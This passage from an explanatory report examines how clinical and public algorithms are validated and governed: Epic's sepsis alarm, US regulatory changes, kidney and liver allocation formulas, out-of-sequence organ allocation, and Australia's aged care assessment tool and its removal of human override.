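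The burden looks heavier on a shorter timescale. A score can correctly predict that a patient will develop sepsis at some point during the stay, yet be of little help to a nurse deciding what to do tonight. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more accurate.

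The study did not measure whether the new version reduces deaths. All four health systems had tuned it to their own patients first, so the results may not apply to hospitals that skip this step.

### Testing on local patients

The table also shows why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's results. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the first version also varied, performing worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

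Local validation means testing a model on the hospital's own patients. The safest way is to run it silently, recording scores without showing them to staff, and then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. The main difficulty is getting enough patients. To estimate a sensitivity of about 33% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs around 85 patients with sepsis, or about 1,200 stays if 7% of patients develop it. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 340 sepsis patients, or 4,900 stays. A hospital the size of Michigan's can collect that many in a couple of months, but a small rural hospital might need years. Small hospitals therefore have the most to gain from sharing data or using the results of someone else's test on similar patients.

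Passing one test is not enough because a model's accuracy can change as patients, equipment or medical practice change, a problem called drift. A new laboratory test or a different way of recording symptoms can alter the scores even if nobody changes the model.

The alarm can also change the data that hospitals use to judge it. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a case counts only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it predicted, making the model look more accurate. But if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition and the useful warning is recorded as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely, but they note that the problem has no standard solution.

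### American rules in late 2026

The 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

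The fourth condition is difficult for a sepsis alarm to meet. A nurse cannot easily check how a proprietary model combined dozens of measurements, especially when the patient may need antibiotics within the hour. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA therefore treated software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. But guidance does not bind companies as a law does, and hospitals continued to use Epic's model.

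The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 with a new version of *Clinical Decision Support Software*. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation" and that the agency, unusually, did not ask for public comment. The FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). But JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that software intended for time-critical use can still come under FDA oversight. A company therefore runs a greater legal risk if it markets its product as an urgent alarm than if it markets the same score as background information.

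A separate transparency rule applies to medical-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of this software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended patients, training data, known risks, test results and monitoring plans. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

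ONC is now abolishing both duties. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, so the old requirements still apply in early December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the agency's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the information was meant for the hospital committees that buy and supervise software, not for doctors at the bedside.

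That reply is persuasive, although such a label is limited because it mostly repeats what the developer measured. Epic's information sheet already reported an AUC, but an independent test was needed to show how differently the model performed at Michigan. Outsiders can still learn from a label what the developer has promised and test the model against it.

Once the rule takes effect, developers will have no federal obligation to monitor predictive tools that the FDA does not regulate as devices. Hospitals will have to monitor these tools themselves or require developers to do so in their purchase contracts. The antidiscrimination rule still applies to hospitals, but using a model that is equally inaccurate for every group may not violate it. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, reports that Epic has promised to keep providing the information voluntarily, a promise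 that does not bind its smaller competitors.

### Would approval before release be better?

Vendors and their supporters object to heavier review on legal grounds and over its cost. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote and was holding back useful software, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts. The government expects its new certification rule to save $1.55 billion, and ONC argues that cheaper certification will attract more developers and give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software vendors, expects several of the changes to help hospitals as well as developers.

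Hospitals have reason to be wary of slow approvals, because a delayed update leaves patients with the older model, and in this case the update was much better. If every round of local training needed new approval, hospitals might also stop adjusting the software to their own patients.

The test results are the best argument against relying on approval. The second version's accuracy varied so much between four health systems that a regulator who judged it by its results at one would have misled the others. Epic also trains the model separately for each hospital, so a regulator would have no single finished product to approve.

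But this is an argument against relying on approval alone. Testing at several dissimilar hospitals before the 2018 release could have revealed the weakness that the Michigan team found three years later. It would not have required new technology or a long trial, since the hospitals already held the records. Regulators can also review such products. In 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool from Prenosis that assesses sepsis risk. A reasonable compromise would require independent results from a few varied hospitals before general release, followed by a silent trial at each new site. Vendors could then update their models without a full review if they repeated the tests.

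Testing after release is also weak because nobody has to act on the results. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The FDA could declare the Therac-25 defective and demand corrections because the machine was a medical device. It has no such power over software that the 2016 law exempts, so each hospital decides when to switch off the first version.

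## Organ transplant rules and public participation in writing them

In the United States, the local organ procurement organisations that recover kidneys from dead donors must offer them to patients in an order set by software, whereas hospitals are free to ignore a sepsis alarm. When a kidney becomes available, the software compares the donor with the patients on the national waiting list and ranks those who could receive it. A surgeon may turn down an offer for one patient, but the next offer goes to the next patient on the list.

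Congress openly gave the ranking decision authority. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 called for a national computer system to match organs with patients. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules and publishes them in full. Transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their relatives hold at least a quarter of the seats on its board, as the researcher David Robinson explained in a talk for Data & Society. He said more than 100,000 people were waiting for a kidney and the system arranged about 15,000 transplants a year. With so few kidneys, some patients will die on dialysis, the treatment in which a machine cleans the blood, whatever the rule.

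Doctors had faced this kind of choice in the early 1960s, when Belding Scribner, a Seattle physician, made long-term dialysis possible but had only four machines. He let doctors decide who was medically suitable and asked a committee of local laypeople to choose among those patients. The public was appalled to learn that the committee had no clear rules and seemed to prefer married men with jobs. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson traces the later tradition of public involvement to Scribner's view that doctors are experts on medicine but not the only experts on ethics.

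### A decade of proposals

Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how patients, doctors and data scientists rewrote the kidney transplant rules between 2004 and 2014. Under the old rules, priority depended mainly on time spent on the waiting list. Young patients often outlived their transplanted kidneys by many years and needed a second transplant, while some of the most durable kidneys went to patients with only a few years to live.

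The first serious proposal was to rank patients by life years from transplant (LYFT), the extra years that a kidney would give each of them compared with dialysis. In February 2007 hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors met in Dallas to discuss it. Robinson said in a panel discussion (*Voices in the Code*, Hendrix, 2023) that they saw forecasts in which patients in their twenties would receive 23% of the kidneys instead of 7%, and the share for patients in their fifties would fall by about half.

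Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the meeting that the new rule would unfairly penalise him for keeping his own kidneys working until middle age. He had run marathons and followed his doctors' advice. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, hospitals objected that a patient's priority could change so much from one kidney to the next that staff would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date.

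The committee turned to age matching, which would have given priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Lainie Friedman Ross, a physician and ethicist, told American Medical News (2011) that the plan discriminated against older people. The committee estimated that the plan would move more than 1,100 kidneys to patients aged 50 and younger. The Age Discrimination Act restricts the use of age in programmes that receive federal money, as the transplant system does. John Friedewald, who later chaired the committee, told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had objected and "so we dropped it".

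What remained was longevity matching, which reserves the best fifth of kidneys, in the first instance, for the fifth of patients likely to live longest. OPTN published this proposal in September 2012, adopted it the following June and put it into effect in December 2014. The committee had run more than 50 simulations by then. In a presentation to the board with the same title as the proposal, Friedewald (2013) set out what each main option would achieve:

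| Option | Forecast gain in life-years, per year of transplants | Share of transplants going to patients over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

The compromise gave up about two-thirds of the life-years LYFT was expected to add. Whether that was justified depends on how much weight one gives to an older patient's chance of a transplant, which simulations cannot determine.

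### The 2014 formula

The rules grade each kidney by ten facts about the donor, such as age, weight and medical history, and each adult patient by four: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. For a patient without diabetes or an earlier transplant, the score is:

0.047 × (years of age above 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1), plus 0.130 if the patient has not started dialysis

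A lower score means a longer expected life. A 40-year-old who has spent five years on dialysis scores 0.705 + 0.564 = 1.27. A 50-year-old who has not started dialysis scores 1.175 + 0.130 = 1.31. In Friedewald's examples, these two patients rank 17% and 18% of the way down the national ranking, so both are just inside the top fifth.

Some patients come ahead of the top fifth even for the best kidneys, including children, people who once donated an organ, and patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney. Patients in this last group had been getting 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for patients without this immune problem. Within each group, patients earn points, mainly one for each year they have waited.

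The formula has no age limit, but age still dominates it. In a snapshot of the waiting list, 97% of patients aged 18 to 25 were in the top fifth, compared with 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and none of those over 55. The legal difference is that age now counts as one of several medical predictors, and only for a fifth of kidneys.

OPTN reported that the score correctly ranks which of two patients will live longer about 69% of the time. A model with every available measurement reached only about 71%, so the committee had given up very little accuracy for a formula that patients could work out themselves.

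### Who checks the results

During the redesign, the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) ran the matching software, while another nonprofit, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, produced the forecasts and analysed the outcomes. UNOS also studies its own work, as in *KAS Turns Four* by Stewart, Wilk and Klassen. Robinson compares the registry to a financial auditor and thinks its plain summaries and graphs mattered as much as its independence, because few patients could have learned much from the raw data.

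After 2014, the gap between Black and white patients' transplant rates narrowed. Robinson attributes this largely to a change in how OPTN counts waiting time. Waiting time used to start when a doctor put the patient on the list, which favored people with good access to care. It now starts when the patient begins dialysis, if that is earlier.

The published analyses also showed that where patients lived affected their chances more than any other factor that was supposed to be irrelevant. Median waits differed more than twofold between groups of states. But Robinson read thousands of pages from the decade of debate and found little discussion of geography. Nobody had to act on the disparity until a court was involved. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther away and less ill. Within days, the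 network replaced the fixed zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes the network's broader move away from fixed boundaries.

### A racial adjustment in the data

The points system awarded no points for race, but it relied on a number that depended on race. Adults who are not on dialysis start to earn waiting time once their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, falls to 20. Laboratories calculate eGFR from a blood test, and the usual equations gave Black patients a result about 16–18% higher, according to ConsultantLive. If a white patient's eGFR was 18, an otherwise identical Black patient's would have been about 21, and the Black patient would have had to become sicker before starting to earn waiting time.

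Two medical societies created the pressure to remove the adjustment when they recommended a race-free equation in 2021. OPTN banned the old equations in July 2022. From January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to review their waiting lists and request the lost waiting time for every Black patient affected, as Poff (2025) explains in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*. One woman told Good Morning America that the start date for her waiting time had moved from 2019 to 2015.

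By June 2025, more than 21,000 patients had regained time on the waiting list, with a median gain of 1.7 years. epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that researchers linked the policy to 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients, though only in the short term. The equations also delayed Black patients' referral to kidney specialists, according to Mass General Brigham, and restoring time on the list can't undo that delay.

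*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Only 40% had their waiting time corrected, and 38% lacked the laboratory records needed to prove how much time they had lost. Patients who had seen few doctors before their kidneys failed were probably the least likely to have old test results, so the remedy may have worked worst for those with the poorest access to care. In June 2025 an OPTN committee asked the board to require hospitals to document which records they search and tell each patient the result. In February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether Black patients could bring a class action against UNOS and Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital (*Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, Daily Journal, 2026).

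### The UK liver score

The UK's scheme for allocating livers has the opposite effect on age from LYFT, although it too tries to maximise benefit. The health service used to offer livers to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its own patients according to need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues recount in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Since March 2018 a national scheme has offered livers from brain-dead donors to named patients, most of whom it ranks by a transplant benefit score. NHSBT (NHS Blood and Transplant), which runs the scheme, defines the score as follows:

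benefit = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

Two invented patients show why the five-year limit matters. All the figures are in years.

| | Patient aged 27 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival within five years, with the transplant | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Expected survival within five years, without it | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| **Benefit score** | **1.5** | **2.4** |
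| Expected lifetime with the transplant | 35 | 13 |
| Expected lifetime without it | 5 | 2 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **30** | **11** |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years, because the score ignores survival beyond the fifth year. Since most recipients survive most of the first five years, the score depends heavily on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and younger patients who could survive longer without one lose priority. A young patient who is ill enough can still come first. If the 27-year-old were as ill as the 62-year-old, the younger patient's score would be 4.7 − 1.8 = 2.9, enough to come first.

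After the scheme began, more livers did go to older patients and fewer to younger ones. Death rates also became more equal across age groups, and fewer patients died in the short term while waiting, which is the best argument for the score. Allen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the score for NHSBT, used simulation to defend the choice of method. Using patients whose records had not gone into the survival models, they compared allocation by need alone, by survival after transplant alone and by the difference between the two. A short horizon also has a statistical advantage, since nobody has reliable data on how today's recipients will fare in 30 years.

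NHSBT has since re-estimated the survival models behind the score. Its results paper examines, for example, how a patient's score would change if the statisticians used a different registration year as the baseline. Re-estimating the models may make the five-year predictions more accurate, but NHSBT's account of the update keeps the five-year definition, so the score still doesn't count survival beyond five years.

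The number of years a rule counts largely determines which generation benefits, even though it looks like a technical setting. Counting a full lifetime favours the young, as LYFT did, while counting five years can favour the old. Patients can see this without statistical training if someone shows them a forecast by age group, like the one in Dallas.

### Skipping the list

Publishing a good rule does not ensure that people follow it. In an out-of-sequence allocation, an organ procurement organisation departs from the ranked list, and patients lose an organ that the software had matched to them. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* states that such allocations generally break OPTN policies. *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025) reports that they rose from about 1% of allocations in 2019 to about 18% in 2024.

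The usual reason is that a kidney deteriorates while staff work through a long series of refusals. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, told CU Anschutz that wider sharing had led to more organs travelling around the country and more going unused, and that staff were "just trying to find a home" for them. If he is right, the reform that made access to organs fairer across regions also gave staff a new reason to depart from the ranking.

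This explanation fits some of the cases well. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* reports that hospitals had already declined 33% of the out-of-sequence kidneys at least 100 times each, and that only 4.5% had no earlier refusal. But the rate of out-of-sequence allocation ranged from zero to 43% between organ procurement organisations, which suggests that local habits matter as well as the kidneys. In an earlier study, described in DocWire News' *Frequency of Kidneys Allocated Out of Sequence*, only a quarter of the out-of-sequence kidneys were in the lowest quality band, and their recipients had the equivalent of two years' less waiting time than in-sequence recipients.

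Recipients do not seem to fare worse. An analysis that one researcher, Yu, discussed with HCPLive (2026) found no significant difference in outcomes for patients or transplanted kidneys. Patients higher on the list lose a chance at the organ, and their hospitals may never learn of the missed offer. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that some hospitals kept private "hot lists" of preferred patients, and that more than 1,200 people had died in five years after the system skipped them. That number does not measure how many of them would have survived with the organ, since some might have been too ill for it or their surgeons might have refused it.

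An organisation that skips patients on the priority list makes two decisions. It first abandons the list for the sake of speed. It then usually makes an "open offer", which lets a hospital choose any of its own patients. Ashlagi and Roth (2026) propose published protocols that would generate a new priority list as staff learn more about the organ's quality. This is better than banning exceptions or tolerating them, because a deteriorating kidney may justify a shorter list but does not justify letting a hospital choose the recipient.

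In February 2025 the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) ordered OPTN to plan how to make its members follow the rules. OPTN (2025) proposed tighter definitions and ways to enforce compliance. Enforcement was difficult partly because staff could hide a skip, deliberately or not, by recording the reason as "Other, specify". HRSA (2025) noted that such entries had increased substantially and told OPTN to consider them in its definition. In August the government launched a public dashboard of skipped patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In December it announced changes to a kidney payment programme that would let patients see more about waiting lists and organ offers, according to the National Kidney Foundation, or NKF (2025). Patients need this information most because they can't complain about an offer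 they don't know about.

### What participation changed

Participation affected the kidney redesign. Many of the experts wanted to maximise life-years and did not get their way, and Robinson found that some were still angry about it years later. He also found that people at the meetings changed their views of what was fair as they listened to one another. In the end most accepted a compromise that nobody had asked for, partly because the process had worn them down.

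Who took part depended largely on luck. Grawe heard of the Dallas meeting through a patients' group, and another activist heard from his own kidney specialist, who sat on the committee. Both needed the time, money and health to attend. People whom no hospital had put on the waiting list were in an even weaker position. Hospitals can lose their transplant programmes if too many patients do badly, so they have reason to turn away anyone who might struggle with follow-up care. One surgeon said at a meeting Robinson attended, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." The redesign did little to change how patients get on the list.

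Some officials doubted that the public had any influence. In a leaked email, UNOS's chief executive compared public participation to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall. The rejection of LYFT is good evidence that the public did influence the kidney redesign, though that was one unusually long process. A more troubling objection is that the public can be unfair. Robinson cites surveys in which people wanted to give former alcoholics lower priority for livers, even when they would do better than other patients.

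The process also took more than ten years from the first review. OPTN expected the new rules to add 8,380 life-years annually, so by that forecast, adopting the same rules three years earlier would have added about 25,000 life-years. But a faster process might have produced different rules, and the committee's second plan ran into legal problems. The delay is a good reason to set deadlines for consultation, but not to skip consultation as Australia did with its aged care assessment tool.

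Deborah Raji, a computer scientist on the panel with Robinson, suggested giving people more power to question a system after its release. She observed that critics of hiring software had moved from seeking a role in its design to seeking outside audits and ways to contest decisions. The kidney case needed both participation in design and later audits. Patients rejected LYFT before it could affect anyone, which an audit after release could not have done. Auditors later measured the geographic gap that the participants had overlooked.

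### Models that nobody can write out as a formula

Patients could discuss the 2014 rules partly because the survival score had only four factors. They would not be able to make sense of the learned numbers inside a neural network. Robinson is still optimistic. He argues that however complex a system is, there is "always a whiteboard somewhere" where people decide what it should do, and that the public's task is to take part in those decisions.

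The Dallas meeting partly supports him. Grawe objected to LYFT's effect on people his age, not to its equations, and analysts can forecast a neural network's effects the same way, by running it on past patients. The public can also decide what a model should predict, how many years it should count and how far any group's chances may fall. Before any of this, the developers should have to show that they need a complex model. In the kidney case, using every available measurement improved the score's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

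But a forecast covers only the groups that someone thought to examine. Patients can use a written formula to calculate their own scores and find an injustice that the analysts missed. They would have to run a learned model to do the same, and the results could change each time the developers retrained it. Analysts independent of the developer would need to give participants new forecasts for every major version.

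Surveys are a quicker way to bring public values into software, taking far less than a decade. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to replace the weights that committees choose for matching living donors with patients. The researchers asked people which characteristics should count, then had them choose between pairs of imaginary patients, and estimated the weights from the answers. But this method records what people think before they have heard from anyone like Grawe, and it could build a common prejudice into the weights.

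## Australia's aged care assessment tool and the loss of human override

In Australia, an algorithm determines how much public money an older person gets for care at home, and the assessor who interviewed that person is not allowed to change the result. This has been the rule since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and a programme called Support at Home took effect. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), the digital questionnaire that assessors complete. American patients and doctors argued over the kidney formula for ten years before it was used to rank anyone, but the Australian government removed assessors' power to override the algorithm without consulting care providers or consumer advocates, according to Senate evidence reported by Aged Care Guide.

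### From an interview to a budget

An older person applies to the government's My Aged Care service, and an assessor visits or telephones them. The assessor enters the answers in the IAT, using whichever of its 11 clinical tests apply, such as those for memory, mobility and depression. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe how the algorithm turns the answers into a funding level:

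1. It starts with functional abilities, such as whether the person can shower and dress.
2. It considers how well the person's present arrangements, such as help from relatives, already meet their needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. This step uses regression equations, formulas that give each factor a weight.

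The person receives one of eight funding levels, a place in a separate programme for people with lower needs, or no ongoing help. When Support at Home began, budgets ranged from about A$11,000 a year at level 1 to about A$78,000 at level 8. A second person, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision but has to follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules. The algorithm therefore has decision authority, although a human signs off the result.

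A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which determines how long the person waits for a place, with targets ranging from one month to seven or eight months. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025), people in the urgent category always receive full funding, while others may start on 60% of their budget. If the software places someone one level and one priority category too low, that person will wait longer and then receive less. The process is slow even without errors. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate from the system's independent monitor, reports a median of 347 days between applying and first receiving ongoing services.

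For most of the programme's first year, outsiders could not read the equations in the third step. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed the release but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

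### How advice became a decision

In April 2023 the department began a three-month pilot, and assessors completed 22,002 assessments with the new questions. The department wanted to use the data to design the funding levels, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough. Taylor Fry's reviewers considered a classification system that would at first run alongside human funding assessments, and thought it prudent to operate it for a time without letting it affect anyone's funding. They wrote that it was "out of scope for us to examine" whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

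The reviewers also found gaps in the data. Assessors seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them to. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few others met the criteria for taking them. The department later told the Ombudsman that over 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. Data on that scale helps to build an algorithm, but it doesn't show that the algorithm gives people the right amount of care.

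In October 2025 the department restricted the use of the software's override function. Its message to managers, scheduled for the day before the programme began, allowed assessors to override the algorithm only to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care. They were not to move anyone between levels, for example from level 3 to level 4. Officials prepared an answer in case staff asked how the department knew the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. The answer cited the 22,000 pilot assessments, although the pilot's outside reviewers had expressly left that question open.

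The tool still had an override button, but anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* puts those contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years, so the employers had good reason to comply.

The department argued that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribes the criteria for each level, so nobody may approve a different one. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules, objected in *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026) that the section never mentions overriding, and said the committee had seen no suggestion of a ban. Both points can be true. A rule that defines who belongs at level 3 stops a delegate from choosing level 4 for those people, even without an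 explicit ban, and legislators can easily miss an unstated effect.

According to an official's email from the same month, the Rules set out the first two steps of the algorithm but not the equations in the third. Delegates therefore had to adopt a result that neither they nor the applicant could fully work out from the law.

### The case for a fixed result

The government defends the fixed rule mainly on grounds of consistency. The royal commission into aged care, which ended in 2021, had asked for a nationally consistent assessment, and the department says a fixed rule gives people with similar needs the same funding. Two assessors who meet the same person may well disagree, and a confident applicant with an articulate family may get a more generous assessment from either.

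Funding is also limited, and at the end of March 2026 about 99,000 people were waiting for an assessment and another 100,000 for a place. Assessors meet the person they are assessing but not the others who are waiting, so most overrides would probably raise funding. Under a fixed budget, each increase would leave less for someone else. Overrides also wouldn't necessarily make the results more accurate. That depends on how many errors assessors correct and how many they introduce, and nobody has published either figure for the IAT.

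These are serious reasons to control overrides, but they don't show that the algorithm is right. A formula can be consistent and still give everyone with early dementia too little. The savings are also uncertain. The Inspector-General of Aged Care calculates that residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person a year, compared with about A$30,000 for support at home. At those rates, an extra A$10,000 a year of home care would pay for itself if about one in nine recipients stayed at home because of it instead of spending that year in residential care.

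Whether it would do so is less certain. The Inspector-General points to a veterans' programme whose members enter residential care almost 13 months later than other older people. But that programme also coordinates care more closely, so extra funding alone might achieve less.

### The case that the tool underestimates need

The most specific criticism concerns dementia. The Inspector-General argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical function in its first step, before it accounts for cognition. If a woman with dementia can turn on a shower and wash, the algorithm can classify her as independent, even if she would scald herself without supervision. Later adjustments may not make up for the low starting point. The pilot's shortage of cognitive tests makes this criticism more plausible but doesn't prove it.

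Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the IAT combines the tests. If each test had an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error among all 11 would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. This figure overstates the danger, because assessors use only the tests that apply, some errors cancel out, and many are too small to change the funding level. The article's more damaging point is that no study has measured how well these combined assessments predict the services people need or what happens to them afterwards.

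Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) mentions people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can take away a person's strength within months. The government has since created an urgent pathway for them, effectively admitting that the ordinary process served them badly. Providers are paid from clients' budgets and the Greens oppose the government, so neither is a neutral judge of how common such cases are.

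The department has attributed some wrong results to the assessors who enter the data. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point". Delegates have 42 days to request a correction of an input error, but an assessor who entered everything accurately and still considers the result unsafe has no equivalent power. Ben Green warned of this arrangement, in which junior staff take the blame for software they did not choose. It also tempts assessors to adjust their answers until the software produces the level they think is right, which would corrupt the data the department uses to improve the software.

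### Why appeals do not give an error rate

An applicant who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests by about the middle of 2026:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Of the 224 requests decided on the merits, 132 (59%) succeeded. Dividing those 132 successes by the roughly 200,000 assessments the department handles in a year gives less than 0.1%. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, although critics could cite the first as evidence that it is usually wrong and defenders could cite the second in its favour.

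People appeal mostly when they think the result is too low, which pushes the success rate up, and hardly anyone appeals against receiving too much. But many people with a bad result never appeal. They may be too ill, have no relative to help, or not realise that the software made a mistake. The Inspector-General makes a similar point about complaints, which take the most effort for the people least able to pursue them. The 215 withdrawals are also ambiguous, since some applicants may have given up while others got what they wanted through a new assessment.

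A successful appeal may also reveal little about the formula. If reviewers must apply the same Aged Care Rules, they can correct a wrong answer about whether someone can dress, but they cannot decide that the Rules give dressing too much weight, so appeals would not correct a flaw in the formula.

Measuring the error rate would require a random sample of people the algorithm has assessed. Independent clinicians could judge what care each person needs without seeing the algorithm's result. If about 10% of the results were wrong, a sample of roughly 900 people would measure that share to within two percentage points. Having two clinicians assess some of the same people would also show how often experts disagree, which limits how accurate any formula can appear.

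### Robodebt and the right to an explanation

Australians had reason to distrust automated decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the federal government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme averaged each recipient's annual income from tax records over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over the whole year, the student's income was A$750 a fortnight. The student correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the averaging made it look as though they had hidden A$750 every fortnight. The government expected the student to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

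In recommendation 17.1 of its 2023 report, the royal commission on Robodebt said that when the government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of the process. It also said the government should publish its business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. In recommendation 17.2, it proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including whether they are fair and easy for the public to deal with.

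Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of a government advisory panel on aged care, has likened the IAT to Robodebt. The comparison is partly unfair. Robodebt had no valid legal basis and inferred a person's fortnightly income from an average, while the IAT applies a rule made under an act of parliament to facts an assessor has gathered about the individual. In both cases, though, the government removed the employee who might have noticed that a result made no sense. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a similar move towards computer-guided budgets in Australia's disability insurance scheme.

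Officials had recommendation 17.1 in mind before the IAT's new role began. In October 2025, one wrote that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". This was true of its design, since anyone with the equations could calculate a result by hand. But the department did not publish information about the algorithm for almost another year, and until then its simplicity did not make it easier to challenge.

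A right of review is hard to use without reasons for the decision. A family told only that their father is at level 3 has nothing specific to dispute, but if the letter explains that the assessor recorded him as able to shower safely, they can reply that he fell twice last month.

### Parliament and the Ombudsman

Complaints reached parliament within months. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that on 9 February 2026 Ryan asked the minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". In mid-April the Ombudsman opened an investigation. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported critics' frustration that the investigation covered complaints about the system and not the algorithm itself. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026)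 made the same objection on behalf of people with motor neurone disease. In June the government ordered a rapid review of how it prioritises applicants, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review would not consider human oversight.

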